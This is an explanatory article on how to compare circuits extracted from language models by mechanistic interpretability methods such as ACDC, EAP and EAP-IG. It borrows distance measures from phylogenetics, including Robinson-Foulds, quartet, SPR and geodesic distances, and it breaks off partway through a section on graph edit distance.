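# How to measure whether two extracted neural network circuits are the same

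## Circuits and evolutionary trees as estimates from data

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks produce their outputs, often by examining circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that a procedure has identified as responsible for one behaviour, such as picking the right name at the end of a sentence. Researchers run a model on a set of prompts, measure how much each internal connection affects the output, and keep the ones that matter most. They then compare the results to find out, for example, whether two kinds of prompt use the same circuit, or whether a circuit that exists early in training is still there at the end. But two runs of the procedure rarely return exactly the same connections, even when the model and the task stay the same.

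In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) extracted circuits for a single name-completion task under several settings from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model widely used in circuit research. One common method returned 12 connections, and a closely related method returned 20. The reported overlap score implies that the two circuits share 9 connections, so 14 of the 23 connections that appear in either circuit appear in only one. Yet the two circuits reproduced the whole network's answers about equally well. With everything outside the circuit disabled, the answer differed from the full model's on 10% of prompts for the smaller circuit and 11% for the larger. Another variant returned 5 connections, only one of which was among the 20, and its answers also differed from the full model's on 10% of prompts.

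Two extracted circuits that differ may be imprecise estimates of the same circuit, or they may be different circuits. Biologists who infer evolutionary trees from genetic data face a similar problem when two genes, or two methods applied to one gene, give different trees. They have built tools for it since at least 1972, when Edward Adams published the first method for merging conflicting trees into one, according to Bryant's *A Classification of Consensus Methods for Phylogenetics*. Whether those tools also work for circuits depends on what a circuit is and how researchers find one.

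### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) read from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP blocks process information within a position. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. At the end, it converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

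Every component adds its output to a shared sum, so the input to any later component contains the output of every earlier one, and the network can be drawn as a computational graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes, and draws an edge from one node to another wherever the first node's output forms part of the second node's input. Edges can therefore skip layers. An attention head has three separate inputs, each with its own incoming edges: the query and key, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in total, with 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that connects the input to the logits.

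Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this level of detail as a choice the researcher makes at the outset, and mention graphs with a node for each neuron or each token position. At any given level, larger models have larger graphs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Two circuits can be compared edge by edge only if their graphs were drawn the same way.

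### A task, and a way to test an edge

The task in the opening case is indirect object identification, usually shortened to IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it with prompts like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", which can be found by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On these prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

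They traced the behaviour by hand, backwards from the output, and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some, the "name movers", copy the remaining name to the output. Backup name movers take over the copying when the regular ones are switched off. This makes circuits harder to compare, because whether a backup head looks important depends on what else the researcher has switched off.

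The basic test of importance is activation patching. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt and stores every component's output, or activation. The corrupted run uses a near-copy of the prompt that lacks the crucial clue. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely. In the third run the model receives the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one node or edge with its value from the corrupted run and lets everything downstream recompute. With $x$ for the clean prompt, $L$ for the score and $e'$ for the corrupted value of an edge $e$, the importance of the edge is

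$$|L(x \mid e \leftarrow e') - L(x)|.$$

A large drop in logit difference means the edge carried something the task needs. If the logit difference barely changes, the edge was unnecessary, at least while all the others were intact.

Patching is one form of ablation, which means replacing a signal to see what changes. Other forms set the signal to zero or to its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a signal's usual level, so they used averages. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another real prompt, arguing that zeros and averages push the network into states it would never otherwise enter. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *CircuitKIT* that switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of extraction methods.

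Ablation also provides the standard check on a finished circuit, its faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. If the score is then $m$, and the intact model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, Hanna and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted input. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

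### Three ways to extract a circuit

**Step-by-step pruning.** Conmy and colleagues' Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) starts with the full graph and a threshold $\tau$, and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the value of one incoming edge at a time with its corrupted value, reruns the model, and measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions). If the replacement increases the divergence by less than $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise, it keeps the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to end a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

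Each decision in this procedure depends on the ones before it. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can drop whichever it tests first, because the other still supplies that information, but it must then keep the second. The result can therefore depend on the order of testing, as Conmy and colleagues found in one case. It can also depend on the form of ablation. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC recovered the correct circuit perfectly when it patched in zeros but did poorly when it patched in values from other inputs, which is the form its developers generally prefer.

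**Gradient scoring.** ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests, which gets expensive quickly. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The backward pass yields gradients, the rates at which the score changes as one nudges each signal. EAP multiplies the gradient by the distance the signal would travel under patching:

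$$\text{score}(e) = (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

The researcher averages each edge's score over many pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. The choice of $k$ therefore largely determines the size of an EAP circuit.

EAP's estimate is rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in true patching scores ($R^2 = 0.27$), but EAP still did better than ACDC overall at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Its characteristic failure occurs when the gradient is flat. If the output score has levelled off around the signal's clean value, a small change to the signal has no effect, so EAP rates the edge as unimportant even though moving the signal all the way to its corrupted value would change the output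 a lot.

Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG (the letters stand for integrated gradients) to deal with this. It averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line from the corrupted input $x'$ to the clean input $x$:

$$\text{score}(e) = (e' - e)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial e}.$$

Five interpolation points were enough for EAP-IG, and it improved greatly on EAP for some tasks. For subject–verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet *are*"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had selected attention heads with no incoming edges, and these heads had to be discarded. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, measured by logit difference, while circuits built from true patching scores soon passed 0.8.

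The 12-edge circuit in the opening case came from EAP, the 20-edge circuit from EAP-IG, and the 5-edge circuit from a version of EAP-IG that blends internal activations instead of inputs. All three gave the full model's answer on roughly nine prompts in ten. Their faithfulness could still be mediocre, because a circuit can score the right name higher without reproducing the full model's margin.

A single attention head or MLP block may do many unrelated jobs. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), use finer units called features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept. To obtain features, the researchers train a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks, then replace those blocks with its features. For a given prompt,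 they freeze the attention patterns (which positions each head takes information from) and add error terms to correct the transcoder's errors, so that the output matches the original network's exactly.

With those parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on the next is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. Tracing is fast once transcoders exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it takes seconds on the smallest of the open Qwen-3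 models and a minute or two on one with 14 billion parameters.

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, whereas ACDC and EAP circuits usually summarise many. Its nodes also depend on the transcoder, which matches the model imperfectly. Without per-prompt corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model reproduced the original model's top next token on half of a set of moderately hard prompts. The first version of attribution graphs also did not explain why attention heads attend to particular positions, a gap that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) set out to fill in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The circuit also depends on the pruning threshold, which the analyst has to pick. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) started with one attribution graph per prompt and got different circuits from it by changing only the thresholds.

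### Trees from aligned sequences

An evolutionary tree, or phylogenetic tree, shows how a group of species descended from common ancestors. The leaves, or tips, are the species, the inner nodes are ancestors, and the lines between nodes are branches. Biologists can't observe how the ancestors branched, so they infer it, now mostly from genetic sequences. They align the same gene from each species so that each row is a species and each column is a matching position in the gene. A tree-building method then looks for the tree that best accounts for the columns. *Efficient Parallel Computation of Nearest Neighbor Interchange Distances* (2012) lists several criteria for choosing it, including parsimony (the tree that needs the fewest changes), distance (the tree that best fits the pairwise differences between species) and maximum likelihood (the tree that makes the observed sequences most probable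 under a model of how sequences change).

The split is the basic unit for comparing trees. Bryant defines a split as the two groups of species produced by cutting one branch. Suppose a tree of five apes pairs the human with the chimpanzee and the orangutan with the gibbon, with the gorilla attached between the two pairs. This tree has two internal branches, which are branches that don't end in a leaf. Cutting one separates the human and chimpanzee from the other three species, and cutting the other separates the orangutan and gibbon from the rest. Cutting a branch that ends in a leaf separates a single species from the others. Every tree of the same species has these single-species splits, so they don't show how two trees differ.

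Suppose one column of the alignment has A for human and chimpanzee and G for the other three. On the tree just described, a single change on one internal branch explains the column. A rival tree that pairs the human with the gorilla requires at least two changes. Parsimony therefore favours the first tree for this column, though other columns may well favour a different tree. If there are few columns, or they conflict, a different sample of positions could change the result.

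### Where the two match and where they don't

Circuit extraction has the same structure. Méloux and colleagues argue that it is a problem of statistical estimation. Each edge has an average importance over all the prompts that could represent the task, which the researcher estimates from a finite sample. A selection rule then turns the estimates into a circuit. When they computed exact patching scores in GPT-2 small prompt by prompt, an edge's score often had a standard deviation close to half its mean. For EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge near the cut-off can therefore easily be included or excluded depending on which prompts are sampled.

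This suggests the following correspondence.

| Role in the analysis | Evolutionary trees | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that a result contains or lacks | Split | Edge |
| Single observation | Alignment column | Prompt, with its corrupted partner |
| Procedure that turns data into a result | Tree-building method | Extraction method |
| Group of observations that may have a structure of its own | Gene | Prompt type, such as a sentence template |

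The last row is the most speculative, but it has some support. Genes from the same species can have different histories, so two gene trees can disagree without either being wrong. Circuits extracted from different prompts seem to differ in a similar way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted circuits for single subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

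Circuits differ from evolutionary trees in three ways. First, biologists usually compare trees whose leaves carry the same species names, but an attention head in one trained network may have no counterpart in the same position in another. Second, two splits that cut across each other cannot belong to the same tree, while the edges of a circuit face hardly any such restriction. Third, biologists usually assume that the species have one true history, which a good method would recover, but a network may have no unique true circuit for a task, a possibility that Makou and colleagues take seriously.

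How much each of these matters depends on what differs between the two extractions. A researcher may draw a new sample of prompts, from the same template or another, or may keep the prompts and change the extraction method. In both cases the network stays fixed and the edges keep their names. The researcher may instead compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training, or models trained with different seeds, the random numbers that fix a run's starting weights and data order. The network then changes too, so any difference between the circuits combines the effect of that change with the variation that repeated extraction would have produced anyway.

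## Distances between trees and their counterparts for circuits

When two circuits come from the same network, their edges carry the same names, so a comparison can begin by checking which edges appear in both. In 1981 Robinson and Foulds proposed a similar comparison for evolutionary trees, which counts the splits that occur in one tree but not the other. *The generalized Robinson-Foulds metric* (Böcker, Canzar and Klau, 2013) calls this distance arguably the most widely used measure of similarity between evolutionary trees. It also describes the distance's best-known flaw, which is that moving a single species can make two trees look completely different. Several other distances avoid this flaw. Most have a possible counterpart for circuits, but researchers have tried only a few of these counterparts.

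### Counting shared splits and shared edges

Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of internal splits of two trees with the same leaves. Their Robinson-Foulds distance is

$$RF = |S_1| + |S_2| - 2\,|S_1 \cap S_2|.$$

In the five-ape example, suppose the rival tree pairs the human with the gorilla but keeps the orangutan and gibbon together. Each tree has two internal splits and they share one, so the distance is 2. A tree with $n$ leaves has at most $n-3$ internal splits, so the largest possible distance is $2n-6$, which is 4 for the five apes.

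To compare trees of different sizes, Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2011), in *On the accuracy of language trees*, divide the count by the total number of splits in both trees:

$$\frac{|S_1| + |S_2| - 2\,|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|} = 1 - D, \qquad D = \frac{2\,|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}.$$

$D$ is the Dice coefficient, an old measure of the overlap between two sets. Circuit researchers usually report a close relative, the Jaccard index, often under the name "intersection over union". For two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ it is

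$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|} = \frac{D}{2-D},$$

where $D$ is now the Dice coefficient of the two edge sets. The second equality holds because the two set sizes add up to the size of the union plus the size of the intersection.

For the 12-edge and 20-edge circuits from Méloux and colleagues, which share 9 edges, the Robinson-Foulds count is 14, or 0.44 after division by 32, the sum of their edge counts. The Dice coefficient is 0.56 and the Jaccard index is 0.39. The Jaccard index rises whenever the Dice coefficient does, so the two always rank pairs of circuits the same way, but their averages can disagree. Suppose one set of comparisons gives Jaccard scores of 0 and 1, and another gives 0.5 twice. The mean Jaccard index is 0.5 for both sets, but the mean Dice coefficient is 0.5 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

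### One moved leaf, one replaced head

In a caterpillar tree, the leaves hang one after another from a single line of branches. If the leaves are numbered 1 to 20 in order, the tree has 17 internal splits, from {1, 2} against the rest to {19, 20} against the rest. Each split puts leaf 1 on the same side as leaf 2 and on the opposite side from leaf 20. If leaf 1 is moved to the far end, next to leaf 20, every internal split of the new tree puts leaf 1 with leaf 20 and away from leaf 2. The two trees therefore share no internal splits, and their Robinson-Foulds distance is 34, the maximum for trees of this size, although only one leaf has moved.

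Yet the other 19 leaves have the same relationships to one another as before. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the 20 leaves, and the tree connects the chosen four differently only if leaf 1 is among them. That happens in 969 cases, or 4/20 of the total.

The Robinson-Foulds distance reaches its maximum for many pairs of trees. In *Information theoretic Generalized Robinson-Foulds metrics for comparing phylogenetic trees*, Smith (2020) compared an 11-leaf caterpillar tree with 100,000 random trees. About 86% of the random trees were at the maximum distance from it, and the distances took only six different values.

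Something similar can happen with circuits. Suppose an extraction returns seven nodes: the input, five attention heads called A, B, H, C and D, and the output. Head H carries five of the ten edges:

- edges at H: A→H, B→H, H→C, H→D, H→output
- other edges: input→A, input→B, A→C, C→output, D→output

A second extraction returns the same circuit, except that a different head, H′, takes H's place and has the same connections. The two circuits share 5 edges out of 15, an edge Jaccard index of 0.33. They share 6 nodes out of 8, a node Jaccard index of 0.75. (Every circuit contains the input and output, and leaving these out lowers the node score to 4/6.)

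The problem is less severe for the circuit than for the caterpillar tree because an edge involves only two nodes, whereas a split divides all the leaves in the tree. Replacing a head can change only the edges attached to it, so the edge score is most misleading when most edges are attached to a few heads.

### The choice of unit

Measured circuits show the same gap between node overlap and edge overlap. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small, the edge Jaccard index was often 0.05 to 0.15, far below the overlap in nodes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports both node and edge overlap for models that rate text, and treats edge overlap as the stricter test. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, any two of the rating tasks shared about half or more of their components when each circuit was cut to its top 200 edges.

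Finer units can lower the score further, so two tasks that share most components may share few neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual neurons. When circuits were extracted with EAP-IG, the component circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00. Those for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. The index for neuron circuits was at most 0.19 in every model, except for one pair of closely related question-answering tasks.

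A set comparison also depends on how the researcher selects the members of each set. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict steps in formal proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. They ranked attention heads by their number of circuit connections, kept the top ten from each model, and found a Jaccard index of 0.666 on prompts that both models answered correctly. But many heads had equal counts, and the code broke ties by taking heads in their listed order. When ties were broken at random, the index fell to 0.028, even though the circuits and scores were unchanged.

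Sheng and Fu also tried a coarser unit than the edge. They grouped connections by layer, by the types of component at each end, and by whether those components also belonged to circuits for simpler proofs. Two different edges in the same group count as a match. The top ten groups had a Jaccard index of 0.163, about the same as the random baseline.

The Jaccard index can also be low when one circuit lies inside another. If a 50-edge circuit sits within a 200-edge circuit, $J$ is 0.25. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) therefore adds a score that divides the number of shared nodes by the size of the smaller circuit. For circuits that reverse, swap or shift the parts of a string, the Jaccard index was between 0.36 and 0.42, while about 60% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger. Makou and colleagues measured containment in each direction separately, and found that circuits for rare inputs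 contained a larger share of the edges of circuits for common inputs than vice versa.

### Matching parts that nearly agree

All the scores so far treat two units as either identical or different. Generalized Robinson-Foulds distances allow partial agreement by pairing each split in one tree with at most one split in the other. Each pair adds a penalty that grows as its two splits agree less, each unpaired split adds a fixed penalty, and the distance is the smallest total over all possible pairings.

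Böcker and colleagues work with rooted trees, where the unit is the clade, meaning all the leaves below a given node. For clades $Y$ and $Y'$ their cost is

$$\delta_k(Y, Y') = 2 - 2\left(\frac{|Y \cap Y'|}{|Y \cup Y'|}\right)^k,$$

and an unpaired clade costs 1. Identical clades cost nothing, while pairing two disjoint clades costs as much as leaving both unpaired. The exponent $k$ sets the strictness, and for very large $k$ the result approaches the ordinary Robinson-Foulds distance. In their example, moving one leaf in a ten-leaf tree raises the Robinson-Foulds distance to its maximum of 16. With $k = 1$, most clades {1, …, $j$} find a close partner in {2, …, $j$}, and the distance comes to about 4.

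The pairing that gives the smallest distance may still make little sense. In the same example, it also joins {1, 2} with {1, 10}, although {1, 2} lies inside all the other clades of its tree and {1, 10} lies inside none of their partners. Böcker and colleagues rule this out by requiring nested clades to have nested partners, which raises the distance to about 4.7. They prove that finding the best pairing under this rule is NP-hard, so known exact methods can take exponentially longer as trees grow. Without the rule, standard matching algorithms find the best pairing quickly.

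Smith drops the rule and changes the cost. A split sorts the leaves into two groups, so one can measure how far knowing a leaf's group in the first tree reduces the uncertainty about its group in the second. If $S_1$ divides the leaves into $A_1$ and $B_1$, and $S_2$ divides them into $A_2$ and $B_2$, the mutual clustering information of the pair is

$$I(S_1; S_2) = \sum_{P \in \{A_1, B_1\}} \; \sum_{Q \in \{A_2, B_2\}} p(P \cap Q)\, \log_2 \frac{p(P \cap Q)}{p(P)\,p(Q)},$$

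where $p$ is the fraction of all leaves in a group. In the 20-leaf caterpillar, the split between leaves 1–10 and leaves 11–20 contains one bit of information. After leaf 1 moves, the closest split in the new tree differs only in that leaf, and the two share 0.76 bits. Adding up the best pairs and dividing by the information in a whole tree gives a normalized distance of about 0.29, where the Robinson-Foulds distance gives 1.

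Smith tested the information-based distance against many others. In one test, he simulated genetic data on a known 50-leaf tree, corrupted some of the data, and inferred a tree from the result. More corruption should produce a tree farther from the true one. When he compared datasets with different amounts of corruption, the information-based distance ordered them correctly about 94% of the time, against 78% for Robinson-Foulds. It took 410 microseconds per pair of 50-leaf trees, against 26 for Robinson-Foulds. Its main theoretical weakness is that it scores each pair of splits separately, so it counts information shared by splits in the same tree more than once.

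A circuit version would pair edges or heads instead of splits. It could match one name mover with another, using the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to heads. In the example above, H and H′ would then match if both copy names to the output. This comparison would assume that the roles have been identified correctly and that each head has one main role. Backup heads, which take over only when others are off, make the second assumption less plausible.

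Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, have tried something close to this on real circuits, without needing role labels. They use optimal transport, a method that measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. They scale each circuit's edge scores to add up to 1, giving distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, and set a cost $c(e, e')$ for shifting weight from edge $e$ to edge $e'$. This cost can depend on how far apart the edges are in layer, head and type. The distance is

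$$d_{OT} = \min_T \sum_{e, e'} T_{e,e'}\; c(e, e'),$$

where $T_{e,e'}$ is the amount of weight shifted from $e$ to $e'$, and the shifts together must turn $p_1$ into $p_2$. If all ten edges in the H and H′ example have equal weight, half the weight stays where it is. The other half moves from H's edges to the matching edges of H′ at some cost $c$, so the distance is $c/2$. It is small if H and H′ are neighbours and larger if they are many layers apart. The best $T$ also shows which edges replaced which, an advantage that Hyun and Meyer (2026), in *Optimal Transport for Network Comparison*, emphasize over ordinary graph distances. The weak point is $c$, since heads in the same layer may do unrelated jobs.

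Lei and colleagues tested whether their distances between circuits track how fine-tuning on one task affects accuracy on another. They extracted EAP circuits from Qwen-2.5-3B, an open language model, for different patterns of logical reasoning, then fine-tuned the model on one pattern and measured how much its accuracy on the others changed. The changes were larger for patterns with closer circuits, and this held for all their distances and across random seeds and data samples. This is better support for a distance than its mathematical appeal, because it ties circuit similarity to the model's behavior. It doesn't show that optimal transport is better than simpler measures, though, since those also tracked the changes in accuracy.

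### Comparing small subsets

The quartet distance compares how two trees pair the leaves in every set of four, rather than comparing their splits. An unrooted tree can pair four leaves in one of three ways, for example 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The distance is the fraction of four-leaf sets that the two trees pair differently. It is 0.2 in the caterpillar example, and its expected value for two random fully resolved trees is 2/3.

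Pompei and colleagues explain that when two subtrees trade places, the Robinson-Foulds distance depends on how many branches lie between them, whatever their size, while the quartet distance depends on how many leaves they contain. The quartet distance is therefore the better choice when how many leaves moved matters more than how far they moved.

The number of four-leaf sets grows quickly with tree size, and Smith's program took about 2,100 microseconds to compute the quartet distance between two 50-leaf trees, about 80 times as long as the Robinson-Foulds distance took. For large trees, a random sample of sets is enough, and *Reconstructing Cell Lineage Trees from Phenotypic Features with Metric Learning* (2025) uses one. The quartet distance also counts some information more than once, because quartets that share leaves are not independent.

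For circuits, one could choose small sets of components and check whether both circuits connect them in the same way. No published study seems to have done this, and it has two problems. In a small circuit, one replaced head could still change most of the score, because each item belongs to a fraction $4/n$ of all four-item sets, which is a fifth for a tree with 20 leaves but more than half for a circuit with seven nodes. In a large network, most sets of components have no edges in either circuit. Counting these sets as agreement would make almost any two sparse circuits look alike, so a usable version would have to leave them out.

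### Counting moves

Rearrangement distances count the fewest moves needed to turn one tree into the other. A subtree prune and regraft (SPR) move cuts off a subtree and reattaches it anywhere else. A nearest neighbour interchange (NNI) swaps subtrees on either side of a single internal branch. Moving the caterpillar's leaf from one end to the other takes one SPR move but 17 NNI moves.

When bacteria exchange genes, the tree for an exchanged gene can place a whole group in a new position, so the number of SPR moves gives some idea of the number of exchanges. But SPR distance ignores how far a group has moved, which *Tree congruence* (Vidovic, 2019) gives as a reason not to use it for measuring similarity. It also ignores the size of the group. *Approximating SPR Distance Between Phylogenetic Trees with Graph Neural Networks* (Castanheira, Bugalho and Vaz, 2026) compared two 55-leaf bacterial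 trees that were 8 moves apart and found that 21 leaves had changed position.

Computing the exact SPR distance between rooted trees is NP-hard. Castanheira and colleagues could compute it for trees with 20 to 90 leaves, but not for all the trees in their collection, which had up to 9,500 leaves. A fast approximation correlated with the exact distance at 0.98 to 0.99 on small trees, but gave only about 65% of the true distance for one group of bacteria and 71% for another. The approximation is good enough for ranking pairs of trees but less suited to counting events.

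A circuit version would need a list of allowed moves, such as replacing a head while keeping its connections, or rerouting one edge. If replacing a head is allowed, the H and H′ circuits are one move apart. This distance is easy to interpret, but it treats all moves as equally important. Circuits also have no counterpart to gene exchange, so the number of moves doesn't count real events. Graph edit distance, discussed below, generalizes this idea.

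### Using branch lengths

Branches in an evolutionary tree often have lengths that show how much change took place along them. *Computing Geodesic Distances in Tree Space* (Owen, 2009) reports that almost all earlier tree distances ignored these lengths. The exception was a weighted version of Robinson-Foulds, which adds up the differences in length between matching branches and counts a missing branch as having length zero.

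Billera, Holmes and Vogtmann proposed a more geometric solution in 2001. In their space of trees, all trees with the same branching pattern form a region called an orthant, whose coordinates are the lengths of the internal branches. Shrinking an internal branch to zero moves a tree to the edge of its region, where the neighbouring branching patterns begin. The distance between two trees is the length of the shortest path through this space. With four leaves there are three possible patterns, so the space consists of three half-lines that meet at a point. Two trees with internal branches of length 3 and 2 are 1 apart if they have the same pattern and 5 apart if they don't, because the path then has to run through the meeting point.

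The distance thus treats a conflict between two very short branches, which the data may barely support, as minor. *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Geodesic Distances in Tree Space* (Owen and Provan, 2009) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for the distance, which makes it practical for large trees. The basic distance requires both trees to have the same leaves, a limit that *Distances between Extension Spaces of Phylogenetic Trees* (2024) addresses. *Statistics for Phylogenetic Trees in the Presence of Stickiness* (2024) describes a stranger weakness, which is that the average of many trees can stay stuck at a tree with some branches missing even as the sample grows.

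In a circuit, the natural equivalent of a branch length is an edge's importance score. But the geometry loses most of its purpose. Tree space has separate regions because conflicting splits cannot occur together, whereas almost any set of circuit edges can. All weighted circuits from one graph therefore fit in a single region, and the shortest path between two of them is a straight line. The Billera-Holmes-Vogtmann distance becomes the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of edge scores:

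$$d = \sqrt{\sum_e \left(w_1(e) - w_2(e)\right)^2}.$$

Researchers do use weighted comparisons of this simpler kind. Lei and colleagues compute a weighted Jaccard distance,

$$d_J = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min\{w_1(e), w_2(e)\}}{\sum_e \max\{w_1(e), w_2(e)\}},$$

in which an edge near the cut-off makes little difference whether or not it gets in. They list a weighted "edit distance" as a separate measure, with $\sum_e |w_1(e) - w_2(e)|$ on top and the same sum of maxima below. The difference between two numbers is always the larger minus the smaller, so the two measures are the same, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Of the three distances that tracked interference in their experiment, only two were really different.

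A weighted score assumes that importance scores from the two extractions are on the same scale. This assumption is doubtful when the tasks or scoring methods differ, and rescaling each circuit's scores to the same total only partly helps. The weighted score is also affected by errors in the importance scores, and these errors can be large for EAP.

### Networks with merging branches

In a tree, each node has at most one parent. When species hybridize or exchange genes, their lineages merge, so biologists draw a phylogenetic network, in which a node can have several parents. Phylogenetic networks and circuits are both directed graphs without cycles, so distances between phylogenetic networks might seem the best models for comparing circuits.

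The simplest distance between phylogenetic networks extends Robinson-Foulds by listing each node's cluster, the set of leaves that descend from it. Clusters alone can miss differences in how lineages merge. A refinement divides the leaves into three groups for each node: those reachable from the root only through the node, those also reachable by a route around it, and the rest. *Comparison of Tree-Child Phylogenetic Networks* (Cardona, Rosselló and Valiente, 2007) reports that even this refinement gives a distance of zero between some networks that differ.

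One way to compare two networks is to count paths. Each node gets a list of the number of different paths from it to each leaf, and the distance between the networks is the number of lists that occur in one but not the other. For trees, this equals the Robinson-Foulds distance, and it is quick to compute. It is certain to tell different networks apart only in the "tree-child" class, where every internal node has at least one child with no other parent.

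Rooted trees can also be compared by triplet distance, which is based on which two of every three leaves are most closely related. In a network, the same three leaves can have more than one arrangement, because different routes through the merging nodes give different trees. A comparison would have to use sets of arrangements.

Other network distances count the operations needed to turn one network into another, and are often slow to compute. Landry (2025), in *Comparing networks of life*, defines one based on removing and adding pairs of neighbouring leaves, and proves that computing it is NP-hard even between a tree and a network. Landry's exact algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of merging nodes and applies only when the merges are well separated. That suits species that hybridize occasionally, but in a circuit most heads can have several incoming edges, so merging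 is the normal case.

These methods also rely on named leaves, while a circuit usually has a single output and names for all its components. Applied directly to circuits, the path-count distance would reduce each component to one number, its count of routes to the output, so many different circuits would look identical. A cluster version could compare which later components each head can reach, but in a dense circuit most heads reach most later components, so it would detect few differences.

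Comparing complete input-to-output paths looks more useful. The example circuit has seven such paths, and all but input→A→C→output pass through H. After H′ replaces H, the two circuits share 1 path out of 13, a path Jaccard index of 0.08, compared with 0.33 for edges and 0.75 for nodes. Large circuits have far too many paths to list, but the shared paths can be counted without listing them. A path belongs to both circuits exactly when all its edges do, so one can keep only the shared edges and count the paths that remain, working forward one node at a time.

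Path overlap would suit a claim that information takes the same route in two cases. It assumes that information really flows along the whole length of each path drawn in a circuit, which edge-by-edge importance scores don't establish. It is also very sensitive, since a single missing edge can remove many paths. Path overlap would be better justified for attribution graphs, because their direct effects are linear and multiplying them along a path gives that path's contribution. Comparisons of circuits by clusters, triplets or whole paths all seem to be untested.

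### Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance applies to any two graphs. It is the lowest total cost of the changes that turn one into the other, where a change adds, deletes or replaces a node or an edge. With $Y(G_1, G_2)$ for all sequences of changes that lead from $G_1$ to $G_2$, and $c(x)$ for the cost of a change, *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) writes it as

$$GED(G_1, G_2) = \min_{(x_1, \ldots, x_k) \in Y(G_1, G_2)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(x_i).$$

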